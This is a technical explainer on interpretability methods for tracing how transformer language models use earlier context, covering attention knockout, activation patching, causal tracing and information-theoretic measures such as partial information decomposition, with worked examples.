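Deleting "Fido" from a prompt removes the name from every route to the last position. To separate the routes, researchers keep the text the same and alter the network's computation. They can block attention between chosen positions in chosen layers, which removes one route without blocking the others. They can also replace the hidden state at one position with a state from another run and check whether the output changes.

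### Closing one route at a time

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) call the blocking technique "attention knockout" in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. For a chosen pair of positions, it sets the later position's attention score for the earlier one to minus infinity in every head of a layer, so the later position gives the earlier one zero weight. Causal attention blocks later text in the same way.

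Suppose a prompt contains an earlier block, then some positions in between, then the last position. This procedure tests both the direct and the relayed route from the block:

1. Run the model normally and record the next-token distribution.
2. Block attention from the last position to the earlier block, which closes the direct route.
3. Undo that, and block attention from the positions in between to the earlier block, which closes the relayed route.
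4. Block both.
5. Compare each altered run with the normal one, by the KL divergence or by the rise in loss on the actual next token.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with the blocking limited to a range of layers, moving the range up the network.

If step 4 covers every layer, no path remains from the block to the last position. This gives the same result as masking attention to the block throughout the run, so it measures total dependence on the block, as text removal does. In the two-layer Fido model, step 2 closes the two direct paths and step 3 closes the two relayed ones. Limiting step 2 to layer 2 closes only the path on which the name stays in its own column until the final attention step.

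To measure direct dependence on the whole context at a given layer, one blocks attention from the last position to all earlier positions in every layer above it. The output then depends only on the recent state R. Attention among the earlier positions can remain unblocked because it can no longer affect the last position.

Blocking attention to a stretch of text also increases the weights on the remaining positions. If a head gives the blocked text a total weight of 0.6 and everything else 0.4, setting the blocked scores to minus infinity makes the softmax scale the remaining weights up to sum to 1, so the other positions contribute 2.5 times as much as before. Setting the blocked weights to zero after the softmax avoids this, but the head's output is then often unusually small. In both cases, some of the change in the prediction may come from the unusual output rather than the missing information.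 Blocking an equally long stretch of text that should be irrelevant is a useful control.

### Routes that can stand in for each other

Suppose the procedure gives these results for one earlier block, with blocking in all layers:

| Blocked | Rise in loss (bits) |
|---|---|
| Direct route | 0.2 |
| Relayed route | 0.1 |
| Both | 1.5 |

The effects of cutting each route alone add up to 0.3 bits, a fifth of the effect of cutting both. The prediction depends heavily on the block, but either route can supply most of what the other normally provides. A researcher who cut only the direct route would wrongly conclude that the block hardly matters.

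The value of the direct route depends on whether the relayed route is open. Closing the direct route loses 0.2 bits if the relayed route is open and 1.4 bits (1.5 − 0.1) if it is already closed. For the relayed route, the corresponding losses are 0.1 and 1.3 bits. Averaging each pair gives 0.8 and 0.7 bits, which add up to 1.5, but averaging is only a convention for dividing the overlap. The chain rule has the same difficulty with information that A and R share.

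Adding the effects of single cuts can also overstate dependence. Suppose the positions in between carry information about where in the block the last position should attend, and the last position then attends there directly. Each route is useless without the other, so cutting either one might have the same effect as cutting both, say 1.5 bits. Adding the two single-cut effects would then give twice the true total.

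Layers can substitute for each other, as routes can. If the last position can retrieve a fact in either layer 20 or layer 25, blocking attention in only one of them has little effect. Geva and colleagues therefore block several neighbouring layers at a time. In GPT-2, blocking attention to the words that express a relation had no significant effect when they blocked one layer, but it did when they blocked more layers together. Blocking more layers also disrupts more of the computation, so a larger effect isn't necessarily a more accurate measurement.

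### Attention knockout in factual recall

Geva and colleagues used prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should continue with "Apple". They tested the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, which has 48 layers, and GPT-J, which has 28, on about 1,200 prompts that each model answered correctly. They blocked attention from the last position to the subject ("Beats Music") or to the remaining words, in windows of nine layers for GPT-2 and five for GPT-J.

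Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words reduced it by 35–45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers. Geva and colleagues conclude that the last position first receives information about the relation ("is owned by") and then uses it to extract the right attribute from the subject.

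Most of the subject information came from the subject's last token. When that was the only subject token the last position could attend to, the prediction usually stayed intact. Blocking it and leaving another subject token open typically reduced the prediction's probability by 50–100%. In "Beats Music", information from "Beats" therefore seems to reach the last position largely through "Music", even though that position attends directly to the subject.

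The upper attention layers seem to do more than copy a finished answer. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the output of at least one attention layer at the last position, once unembedded, had the model's answer as its top-ranked token. Blocking attention to the subject reduced this to 30.2%. Just before the extraction, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state.

Geva and colleagues acknowledge that some of the subject information may have reached the last position in layers below the blocked window, so the 60% figure doesn't mean that 60% of it takes the direct route in those layers. The result for the relation is also hard to interpret, because the positions at "is" and "owned" can attend to "Beats Music". Blocking them may remove subject information they pass on, as well as information about the relation. Step 3 of the procedure, which Geva and colleagues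 didn't run, would help to separate the two.

Another problem is that blocking attention to the first token substantially lowers the probability, whatever that token is. When Geva and colleagues repeated the experiment without blocking the first position, the largest drop for the subject was 40% instead of 60%. In layers 5–20 of GPT-J, the drop for the other words was less than 5% instead of about 20%. The peaks stayed in the same places, but a good part of their size had come from the first position.

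*Lost in the Middle* (2025) reports a similar pattern in GPT-2 Small. Disrupting attention to a position usually impaired recall only for that position and its neighbours, but disrupting attention to the first token impaired recall across the whole sequence. Researchers call such a token an attention sink because heads give it a lot of weight regardless of its content. Researchers who block attention to an opening passage should therefore leave the first token unblocked, or report results with and without it blocked.

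### Evidence from newer models

*What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) applied attention knockout to the 28-layer Qwen2.5-1.5B. It tested facts supplied in the prompt, while Geva and colleagues tested facts from training. Blocking attention from the answer position to the stated attribute mattered only in the last five-layer window, layers 23–27, where it removed 59% of the benefit of having the fact in the prompt (interval 41–81%). Blocking attention to the subject made no difference in any window.

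The paper attributes the rest of the benefit to relay tokens. The knockout alone can't establish this, because the answer position might already have obtained the attribute below layer 23. A second experiment makes this alternative less likely. Replacing the state at the attribute's position with one from a run with a different attribute switched the answer completely in every block of layers except the last few. If the answer position had already held a usable copy of the old attribute by then, the switch should not have been complete. Blocking the relays as well would be a more direct test.

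Attention knockout doesn't work on every recent model. Qwen3.5-2B has Gated DeltaNet blocks, which combine all past tokens into one running state, so they have no separate link to each token to cut. Replacing hidden states still works in that model, and the effect of replacing the attribute's state dropped sharply at block 19 of 24.

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, extended a different part of the factual-recall work, on how information builds up at the subject's last token before it reaches the last position, to 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. In GPT-2, Geva and colleagues had found that cancelling ten early MLP updates at that token removed about 88% of the subject-related words among its top predictions, compared with less than 30% for attention updates. Choe and colleagues found that early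 MLPs were also important in GPT and LLaMA models, but that early attention mattered more in Qwen models. The DeepSeek model in their main results showed the same pattern as Qwen, but it is a distilled version of a Qwen model, so it isn't independent evidence.

Two of Choe and colleagues' tests gave conflicting results for the Qwen models. Restoring the early attention outputs in a damaged run brought back much of the answer, but removing those outputs from a repaired run did little harm. They think the removal method didn't suppress attention enough, and when they set the updates to zero in five consecutive layers, the results were in line with the restoration test. Redundancy might also explain the conflict. Restoring a component tests whether it is enough to produce the answer, while removing it tests whether the network can produce the answer without it, and both can be true if another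 component can take its place.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) measured the length of the vector that attention in LLaMA-3-8B carries from the subject to the last position, without blocking this route. The vectors were long in the middle layers for both correct answers and errors associated with the subject, and shorter for errors unconnected to it. This fits Geva and colleagues' account, but a long vector need not have much effect on the output, since later layers may not use it or may cancel it.

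### Moving the last position's state to another prompt

To test whether R is sufficient at some layer, one can move it into a different context. Suppose the source prompt is "Fido is a good", which the model continues with "dog", and the recipient prompt is "Tom is a good", which it continues with "cat". One runs the recipient prompt up to the chosen layer, replaces the state at "good" with the state from the source run, and then runs the remaining layers. If the output switches to "dog", the upper layers take the relevant information from R. If the output stays at "cat", they still take that information from the earlier positions.

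The result can also lie in between. One way to score it is

score = [p(dog after transfer) − p(dog in recipient)] / [p(dog in source) − p(dog in recipient)]

If the probability of "dog" is 90% in the source run, 10% in the recipient run and 70% after the transfer, the score is 0.75. The score must be 0 at the embedding row, because both prompts end in "good" and the transfer changes nothing. It must be 1 at the top row, because R alone determines the output.

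If the two prompts have the same length, moving R from the Fido run into the Tom run creates the same row of states as moving A from the Tom run into the Fido run. One experiment therefore shows both what the output gains from R and what it loses when A changes.

The transfer test resembles the condition I(A;Y|R) = 0, but it is stricter. Conditional mutual information depends only on combinations of A and R that occur in normal runs, where both come from the same prompt. The transfer combines R from one prompt with A from another. If the whole output distribution matches that of the prompt R came from for every such combination, Y is a function of R alone and I(A;Y|R) must be zero. I(A;Y|R) can also be zero when the transfer test fails, because A and R may contain the same fact and the upper layers may use the copy in A.

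| State after the chosen layer | I(A;Y\|R) | Output after transfer |
|---|---|---|
| A and R both hold the name, and the upper layers use R | 0 | "dog" |
| A and R both hold the name, and the upper layers use A | 0 | "cat" |
| Only A holds the name | positive | "cat" |
| R holds the name and the upper layers use it, but the code for R omits it | positive, computed from codes | "dog" |

The second row describes what can happen with raw hidden states above the embedding row. The last row shows that a transfer can succeed even when codes give a positive value, because the transfer uses the full vector.

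A successful transfer between two particular prompts is weaker evidence than success for all combinations. "Fido is a good" and "Tom is a good" have the same grammar, so a successful transfer between them doesn't show whether the upper layers still use the grammar from A. A transfer can also fail for a trivial reason. If the names in A and R conflict, the model may produce something that fits neither prompt.

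### Where the last position picks up a fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed a related method called causal tracing, which uses three runs. In the clean run, the model completes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In the corrupted run, the researchers add random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which lowers the probability of "Seattle". In the third run, they add the noise again but restore one internal vector to its value from the clean run, then measure how much of the lost probability returns.

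Meng and colleagues tested 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The noise reduced the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the hidden state at the subject's last token was most effective around layer 15, where it recovered 8.7 of the 18.6 percentage points lost. The other effective place was the last position in the last few layers. Restoring the state there is a version of the transfer test, with the corrupted prompt as the recipient.

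To find out which layers' attention brings the fact to the last position, they restored attention outputs instead of whole states. Restoring a single layer had a negligible effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last position, the window centred on layer 32 had the greatest effect, raising the probability to 16.5%. This puts the transfer at roughly layers 28–37, between 60% and 80% of the way up the network. Geva and colleagues found that the heads linking subjects to their attributes were mostly in layers 24–45 of the same model. The split-word experiments showed that context within a word arrives much earlier.

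Causal tracing effects aren't shares of a total. The subject's state at layer 15 and the last position's attention around layer 32 are probably two stages of the same route, so restoring either recovers much of the same information. Restoring attention outputs also doesn't show which position the information came from. GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX had similar patterns, with attention dominant at the last token.

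In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) transferred the hidden state at the last position of one GPT-J prompt to the last position of an unrelated prompt. For example, GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". They moved the state at "in" to the end of a generic prompt, such as a request to hear more about something. If that state contains enough information to predict the next token, the model should continue the generic prompt with "New".

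To test what the state contains about later words, they also added the actual next token, "New", after the transferred state and checked whether the model continued with "York". The test set had 1,000 positions with an average of 535 tokens of context. Every position was chosen because GPT-J predicted the next token correctly, so the set leaves out harder predictions.

Accuracy for the next token was highest at the last layer, as expected. Accuracy for the token after that peaked at layer 14 of 28. The state seems to become more specialised in predicting the next token by the upper layers. The results for later tokens are less relevant to direct dependence at the current position, but they show that a state can carry context that its own output doesn't use.

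Accuracy depended heavily on the recipient prompt. For the second token at layer 14, handwritten generic prompts gave an accuracy of about 20%, no better than predicting from the previous token alone. Pal and colleagues then trained a recipient prompt of ten vectors for each layer, keeping the model fixed, and accuracy rose to almost 50%. Because the trained vectors are the same for every source prompt, they can only help the upper layers use what the transferred state contains, and can't supply missing facts about a particular source prompt. A failed transfer into an arbitrary prompt is therefore weak evidence that the state lacks the information.

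### Total, direct and indirect effects of a component

When researchers replace an attention layer's output, later layers receive a different input and may respond to it. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measures this response by separating three effects. Let z be the layer's normal output, z′ its replacement, and M(z) the outputs of all later components when the layer produces z. Y is the logit of the model's top token minus the average logit over the vocabulary.

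- Total effect: Y(z′, M(z′)) − Y(z, M(z)). The layer's output changes and the later components respond.
- Direct effect: Y(z′, M(z)) − Y(z, M(z)). The layer's output changes but the later components keep their original outputs.
- Indirect effect: Y(z, M(z′)) − Y(z, M(z)). The layer keeps its original output, but the later components behave as if it had changed.

(The paper's formula for the indirect effect takes the later outputs from a full run on another prompt. Read literally, that would include changes unrelated to the layer. The version above fits the paper's verbal description and its diagram.)

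Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so with the final normalisation held fixed, the logit is the sum of the layers' contributions. The total effect of replacing a layer then equals the direct effect plus the indirect effect. For example, if replacing a layer directly lowers the logit by 2 and the resulting changes in later layers raise it by 1.4, the total effect is −0.6.

McGrath and colleagues found that this kind of compensation was common in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, which they tested on 1,209 factual prompts. In one example, after they replaced the output of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the correct token than usual. Some late MLPs, which normally reduce the top token's logit, reduced it less after the replacement. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

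The relation was strongest at layer 23 of 32, where the size of the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the compensation. Almost all of the compensation at that layer came from the MLPs. The compensation was incomplete at every layer past 13, so removing one of those layers still did some damage.

*Interpretability in the Wild* attributed similar backup behaviour in GPT-2 to dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of the network. Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may occasionally break a component and so favour networks with backups.

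Attention knockout measures total effects, so the same compensation can hide a route's importance. If blocking a link in layer 18 causes layer 20 to retrieve the same fact, the output barely changes, even though the intact network relied on layer 18. Holding all later components at their original outputs measures what the link contributes in the intact network (its direct effect), while letting them respond tests whether the network needs the link (its total effect). A link can therefore have a large direct effect and a small total effect.

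In this sense, only components at the last position have a direct effect, because information from earlier positions has to pass through attention first.

### What to put in place of a hidden state

McGrath and colleagues compare the four usual replacement values:

| Replacement | Value | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | The network may never have produced such a vector in training |
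| Mean | The average vector over many prompts | The average may not resemble any individual vector |
| Noise | The vector the network computes when the input embeddings contain noise | The noisy embeddings match no real tokens |
| Resampled | The vector from another prompt | It may conflict with the rest of the run |

A zero vector is the easiest replacement to implement, but it removes everything the original vector contained, including features that stay the same across prompts and that later layers rely on. A large drop may only mean that the network works poorly without those features. Using the mean preserves them, but the mean can still be an unusual vector. If half the vectors point strongly towards "dog" and half towards "cat", their average points towards neither and is shorter than any of them.

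A resampled vector is one that the network computes for some prompt, and McGrath and colleagues consider it the most principled choice. But it adds new information as well as removing the old. If a state from a Tom prompt replaces one from a Fido prompt, the output may move to "cat" because the new state supplies the wrong name, even if the upper layers could have produced the original output with no name at all. The new state and the surrounding states may also never occur together in normal use.

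Replacing a state with a mean or a resampled value can give very different results. Suppose R contains only the name, with equal numbers of Fido and Tom prompts. Fido's state gives "dog" a probability of 99%, Tom's gives it 1%, and the average state gives it 50%. On a Fido prompt, the mean replacement produces a loss of 1 bit. Resampling produces a loss of 0.01 bits half the time and 6.64 bits the other half, for an average of 3.3 bits. Resampling is also noisier because it averages the effects of many states instead of measuring the effect of one average state. McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts for each replacement to reduce this noise.

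Resampling lets the researcher choose what changes. If the alternative prompts differ only in the name, most of the irrelevant features stay the same and the effect reflects the name. If the prompts come from unrelated documents, the replacement also changes topic, grammar and style.

Causal tracing results also depend on the strength of the corruption. Meng and colleagues used noise with three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings. Noise with one times the standard deviation did too little damage for them to measure recovery clearly. Their main pattern held under several changes to the noise, including one that also corrupted the token after the subject. Still, agreement between two replacement methods is better evidence than a large effect from one.

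### Dividing a prediction among earlier tokens

Researchers can also attribute a prediction to tokens without altering the run. They can multiply each term in a head's weighted sum of value vectors at the last position by the unembedding matrix, holding the final normalisation fixed. This gives each earlier position's contribution to a logit. For example, if "Fido" has a weight of 0.6 and its value vector would add 3 to the logit of "dog" at full weight, it contributes 1.8.

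These contributions belong to positions in the layer below, and the state at "is" may already contain information from "Fido". Assigning them to the original tokens requires tracing the mixing back through every layer. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, combine each layer's contribution to the logit with an estimate of how much of each input token is in that layer's input states.

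*Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) writes every hidden state as a sum of parts, one for each input token, plus a remainder for the network's constant terms. Attention mixes the parts according to its weights in the actual run. The MLPs aren't linear, so the method replaces their activation function with its tangent line at the actual input. The parts and the remainder then add up to the original final state. Subtracting one token's part from that state and recomputing the next-token probabilities gives a score for that token.

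Such a decomposition combines the direct and relayed routes into a single score per token, so separating them takes further bookkeeping. It also treats the attention weights as fixed. In "Beats Music is owned by", the words "is owned by" may determine which attribute the heads extract from the subject, but their scores leave out their influence on the weights. And because subtracting a token's contribution doesn't change the rest of the computation, the token's score can be large even if the model would make the same prediction without it.

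## How to read values between zero and the maximum

Estimates of conditional mutual information usually fall between zero and the largest possible value. For example, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues report a normalised conditional value of about 0.3 for the latest 16 tokens of web text. This can be read as 30% of the dependence only if the denominator is suitable. Even then, very different networks can produce the same number, and so can estimation errors.

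### The choice of denominator

Take a block of 16 positions at one layer, with R as the code for its last position and A as the code for the other 15. Suppose an experiment gives these values:

| Quantity | Bits |
|---|---|
| I(A;Y) | 0.9 |
| I(R;Y) | 0.6 |
| I(A;Y\|R) | 0.6 |
| I(R;Y\|A) | 0.3 |
| I(A,R;Y), the block's total information | 1.2 |
| H(Y) | 5.0 |
| Largest mutual information in the experiment | 2.0 |

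The conditional value of 0.6 bits then gives three different ratios:

- 0.6 / 2.0 = 0.30, relative to the largest value in the experiment
- 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.50, relative to the block's total information
- 0.6 / 5.0 = 0.12, relative to the entropy of Y

Only the ratio to the block's total can be read as a share of dependence. By the chain rule, that total is I(R;Y) plus I(A;Y|R), so the two shares add up to 100%. Here R provides half of the block's information about Y, and the earlier positions add the other half.

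Ustaomeroglu and colleagues divide by the largest value in the same analysis, across all layers, blocks and generated tokens. This works for comparing layers or blocks, but the ratio depends on what else the experiment includes. Adding a layer where some block shares 3 bits with Y would lower the 0.30 to 0.20, although this block had not changed.

A ratio of this kind also sets a lower limit on the share. The block's total is at least the 0.6 bits that A adds and at most the largest value in the experiment, so a ratio of 0.30 is compatible with any share from 30% to 100%. Dividing the ratio by the block's own normalised value at the same layer, which is 1.2 / 2.0 = 0.60 in the example, cancels the common denominator and gives the actual share, 0.50.

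Ustaomeroglu and colleagues make a similar comparison when they note that their conditional value is much lower than the block's unconditional values. However, their formula gives I(R;Y|A), which is 0.3 bits in the example, or 25% of the total. Reading it as the contribution of the earlier positions would understate that contribution by half.

Dividing by H(Y) instead shows that A removes 12% of the uncertainty about the decision code, beyond what R removes. Some of the remaining uncertainty comes from text outside the block, and some from details that the codes for A and R leave out. If A covered every earlier position and the codes lost nothing, A and R would determine Y. I(A,R;Y) would then equal H(Y), and dividing by either would give the same result.

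Conklin and colleagues instead divide their entropies by the highest possible entropy, the logarithm of the number of directions, so the values lie between 0 and 1. With 64 decision codes, the equivalent denominator here would be 6 bits, giving a ratio of 0.10.

### Different prompts behind the same average

Conditional mutual information is an average over prompts, so a value of 0.3 bits could mean that 30% of prompts depend wholly on the earlier positions, or that every prompt depends on them a little. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues acknowledge that their method describes average behaviour and can't be used to interpret individual prompts.

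To separate these cases, one can compute a pointwise value for each prompt:

i(a;y|r) = log₂ [p(y|a,r) / p(y|r)]

This is the number of bits by which knowing a as well as r reduces the surprise at the actual value of Y. Its average over prompts is I(A;Y|R). The three invented sets of prompts below all have an average of 0.30 bits:

| What R and A provide | Pointwise values |
|---|---|
| In 30% of prompts, R leaves two equally likely values of Y and A settles which is right. In the rest, R determines Y. | 1 bit in 30% of prompts, 0 in the rest |
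| In every prompt, R leaves 16 equally likely values of Y and A rules out three of them. | 0.30 bits in every prompt |
| R indicates one of two animals and is right in 94.7% of prompts. A always identifies the animal. | 0.08 bits in 94.7% of prompts, 4.24 bits in the rest |

A histogram of the pointwise values distinguishes these sets. In the last set, A mostly supports the prediction already made from R and occasionally corrects it. The corrections account for about three quarters of the total, but a sample of only ten prompts would more likely than not include none of them.

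Pointwise values can be negative if A and R together don't determine Y. Suppose R leaves "dog" and "cat" equally likely, and A raises the probability of "dog" to 75%. If Y is "cat", the pointwise value is −1 bit. Averaging over the possible values of Y for the same a and r gives the KL divergence between p(y|a,r) and p(y|r), which is never negative, so it is better for ranking prompts by how much Y depends on A.

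Counting codes is a poor way to estimate pointwise values, because many combinations of A and R are too rare. The two-classifier method, comparing log losses on new prompts, is safer. The classifiers' errors will spread out the histogram, so small values scattered around zero aren't evidence that every prompt depends slightly on A.

*Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) computes pointwise values with the language model itself. It keeps the tokens and their positions fixed, uses attention masks to control which source passages are available to the target text, and measures how much the target's log-likelihood rises above a common baseline. The method needs no classifiers, but as with truncation, the rise may differ from the true pointwise information.

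The masks also block attention between the source passages, so neither can affect the other's hidden states or pass information on through them. The method is therefore suited to measuring what each passage contributes on its own, but not how information normally travels between them.

### Dividing shared information

The 50% share in the example comes from counting R first. Counting A first would give it 0.9 of the 1.2 bits, or 75%. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a way to avoid choosing an order. Their method, partial information decomposition, splits the total into four parts:

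- redundant information, which A and R each provide on their own
- information unique to A
- information unique to R
- synergistic information, which only A and R together provide

These parts have to agree with the ordinary measures:

I(A;Y) = unique to A + redundant

I(R;Y) = unique to R + redundant

I(A,R;Y) = unique to A + unique to R + redundant + synergistic

Subtracting the equation for R from the equation for the total gives

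I(A;Y|R) = unique to A + synergistic

All the information is redundant in the earlier example of identical copies and synergistic in the exclusive-or example. Direct dependence at a layer includes synergistic information, because the upper layers can't use it without retrieving something from A. Measuring direct dependence therefore doesn't require the full decomposition. But the earlier block's share of the total depends on how we count the redundant and synergistic parts.

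The equations alone can't settle the size of the parts. As *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026) points out, there are three equations and four unknowns. If no part can be negative, the invented values allow any amount of redundancy from 0.3 to 0.6 bits:

| Part | With the least redundancy | With the most redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Unique to A | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Unique to R | 0.3 | 0 |
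| Synergistic | 0 | 0.3 |

The information unique to A is thus between 25% and 50% of the total. Picking a figure within that range requires a definition of redundancy.

### The dispute over redundancy

Williams and Beer take each value of Y in turn and calculate how much A and R each reduce the surprise at that value, on average. They take the smaller of the two reductions and average it over the values of Y:

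redundancy = Σ p(y) min[I(Y=y;A), I(Y=y;R)]

Harder, Salge and Polani (2012), in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*, objected that the Williams and Beer definition can count information as redundant when two sources provide the same amount of it, even if they provide different information. Suppose A and R are independent bits and Y is the pair (A, R), with four equally likely values. Knowing either bit raises the probability of Y's actual value from a quarter to a half, which reduces the surprise by 1 bit. The definition therefore gives 1 bit of redundancy, although A and R provide different halves of Y.

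Harder and colleagues proposed an additional requirement, called the identity property. If Y is a copy of A and R, their redundancy must equal I(A;R), which is zero when A and R are independent bits.

The table compares the two approaches on this example and on one from Williams and Beer. In their example, A and R are bits that are never both 1. The other three combinations are equally likely, and each has a different value of Y.

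| Example and definition | Redundant | Unique to A | Unique to R | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent bits, Williams and Beer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two independent bits, identity property | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Three combinations, Williams and Beer | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Three combinations, identity property | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |

(All values are in bits.)

I(A;Y|R) doesn't depend on the definition. It is 1 bit for the independent bits and 0.67 bits for the three combinations. But the share unique to A changes with the definition, from 0% to 50% in the first example and from 21% to 42% in the second.

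The identity property has critics too. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) describes an argument that even independent bits can be redundant about their copy, because each rules out the same amount of probability on wrong values of Y. Relabeling the four values of Y as four letters also leaves little support for the intuition that A and R concern different halves of Y, although the probabilities don't change. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches to the decomposition and find no consensus on which is best.

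*A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains a widely used definition from Bertschinger and colleagues. It defines unique information as the smallest I(A;Y|R) among all joint distributions that keep the relation between A and Y and the relation between R and Y. In the exclusive-or example, neither bit alone is related to Y, so one of these distributions makes all three variables independent. The unique information is therefore zero, and the whole bit of information is synergistic. This definition has the identity property, but according to Liardi and colleagues, critics say it overestimates redundancy by artificially increasing the correlation between the sources.

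Studies of language models still use different definitions of redundancy. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) uses the one from Bertschinger and colleagues. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two mutual information values. In the invented example, the second definition gives 0.6 bits of redundancy and leaves R with no unique information. Two studies could therefore report different shares from identical measurements.

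Another problem is that some parts of the information can be negative when the context is divided into several blocks. Suppose two earlier blocks hold independent bits, R holds their exclusive-or, and Y is a copy of all three. No two of the bits share any information, but any two determine the third. The identity property therefore implies that each bit is redundant with the other two taken together, which produces three separate parts of 1 bit each. But Y has only 2 bits of entropy, so another part must be negative.

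*Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) shows that this conflict occurs whenever there are three or more sources, even if the identity property is required only for independent sources. The proof assumes that relabelling a variable's values doesn't affect the result. *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts* (2025) also gives a three-source system where the parts can't add up to the total under its axioms. A chart that assigns each earlier block a slice of the total therefore needs either a stated order for the blocks or a definition that gives up one of these properties.

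### Errors that produce or hide dependence

An estimate of I(A;Y|R) can be misleading even when its definition and denominator are clear. In the cases below, the name is one bit. It determines Y in every case except the unrelated one, and the codes preserve the name perfectly unless otherwise noted in the table.

| Case | Actual direct dependence | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A, R and Y are unrelated, with 16 equally common codes each and about 10,000 samples | 0 | about 0.3 bits |
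| R holds the name and the upper layers use it from there, but the code for R is wrong in 5.3% of prompts | 0 | 0.30 bits |
| Only A holds the name, and the code for A is right in 81% of prompts | 1 bit | 0.30 bits |

Sampling bias creates the entire value in the unrelated case, and errors in the code for R create it in the second case. A poor code for A instead hides most of the dependence. Real experiments can have all three problems at once, and their effects don't necessarily cancel.

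Four checks help to tell these cases apart:

1. Compute a null value by shuffling within each value of R. In the unrelated case, the shuffled estimates would also average about 0.3 bits. But a poor code for R can still produce an estimate well above the null value.
2. Vary the number of codes for one variable at a time. If more codes for R lower the estimate, the smaller codebook was probably discarding something relevant. If more codes for A raise it, the smaller codebook was probably hiding some of the dependence. Larger codebooks also increase the bias, so each estimate needs its own null value. The codebook for Y should stay the same, since changing it changes what A and R have to predict.
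3. Repeat the calculation at the embedding row and the top row, the two end points with a known answer. If the top row gives 0.2 bits instead of zero, an estimate of 0.3 bits a few layers below deserves little confidence.
4. Report a confidence interval. One way is to resample whole documents and recompute the numerator and denominator together each time. Resampling with replacement duplicates prompts, which adds to the bias of plug-in estimates, so it is cleaner to resample the loss differences from the two classifiers.

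A narrow interval doesn't rule out bias, and a stable value across codebook sizes may only mean that the compressor is too small to benefit from more codes.

### Combining information with interventions

These checks can't show whether the network uses the information in A. Testing this requires an intervention, such as blocking attention from the last position to the positions in A in every layer above the chosen one. The table combines the effect of blocking this direct route with the conditional information. "Low" means close to the null value, and "small" means close to the effect of blocking an irrelevant passage of the same length.

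| Conditional information | Small effect of blocking | Large effect of blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Low | **Likely reading:** R already holds whatever the output needs from A. **Next test:** delete the text of A and see whether the prediction changes. | **Likely reading:** the upper layers read something from A that R also holds. **Next test:** replace the states in A with those from a prompt that differs in one fact, leaving R unchanged. |
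| High | **Likely reading:** the output gets the information by another route. **Next test:** block the relayed route as well. | **Likely reading:** the upper layers retrieve information from A that R lacks. **Next test:** compare the effect of blocking with the pointwise value, prompt by prompt. |

If both values are low and deleting the text doesn't change the prediction, the output probably didn't depend on that text. If both are low but deleting the text does change the prediction, the information most likely reached R below the chosen layer.

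Low conditional information with a large effect can also have less interesting causes. The code for A may omit what the attention heads retrieve, or blocking may have disrupted the network for unrelated reasons, as often happens with the first token. If the states in A are changed to encode a new fact and the output follows it, neither cause explains the result, and the upper layers do read that fact from A.

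When conditional information is high but blocking has little effect, the two measurements appear to contradict each other. One explanation is that another route takes over when one is blocked, and there is evidence of similar substitution between attention heads. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) tested all 1,024 combinations of ten GPT-2 heads on the task of identifying a sentence's indirect object. Three of the heads had almost no effect when patched individually but contributed in combination with others.

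Two types of head also seemed able to replace each other: those that find an earlier copy of a name and those that find what followed an earlier copy. As a pair, they scored 0.226 for redundancy and zero for synergy. (These scores describe the effects of interventions, so they aren't comparable with values in bits.)

If blocking both routes still has little effect, the most likely cause is the code for R, and the next step is to give it more codes. Alternatively, A may cover only one block, and the model may read the same fact from elsewhere in the context. Blocking attention to all earlier positions would test this.

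High conditional information together with a large effect from blocking is the best evidence for direct dependence, but both numbers are averages, and different prompts may account for each. If 30% of prompts depend wholly on A, blocking should make predictions much worse on those prompts and barely change the others. If predictions get worse mainly on the other 70%, the conditional information and the blocking experiment are probably detecting different things.
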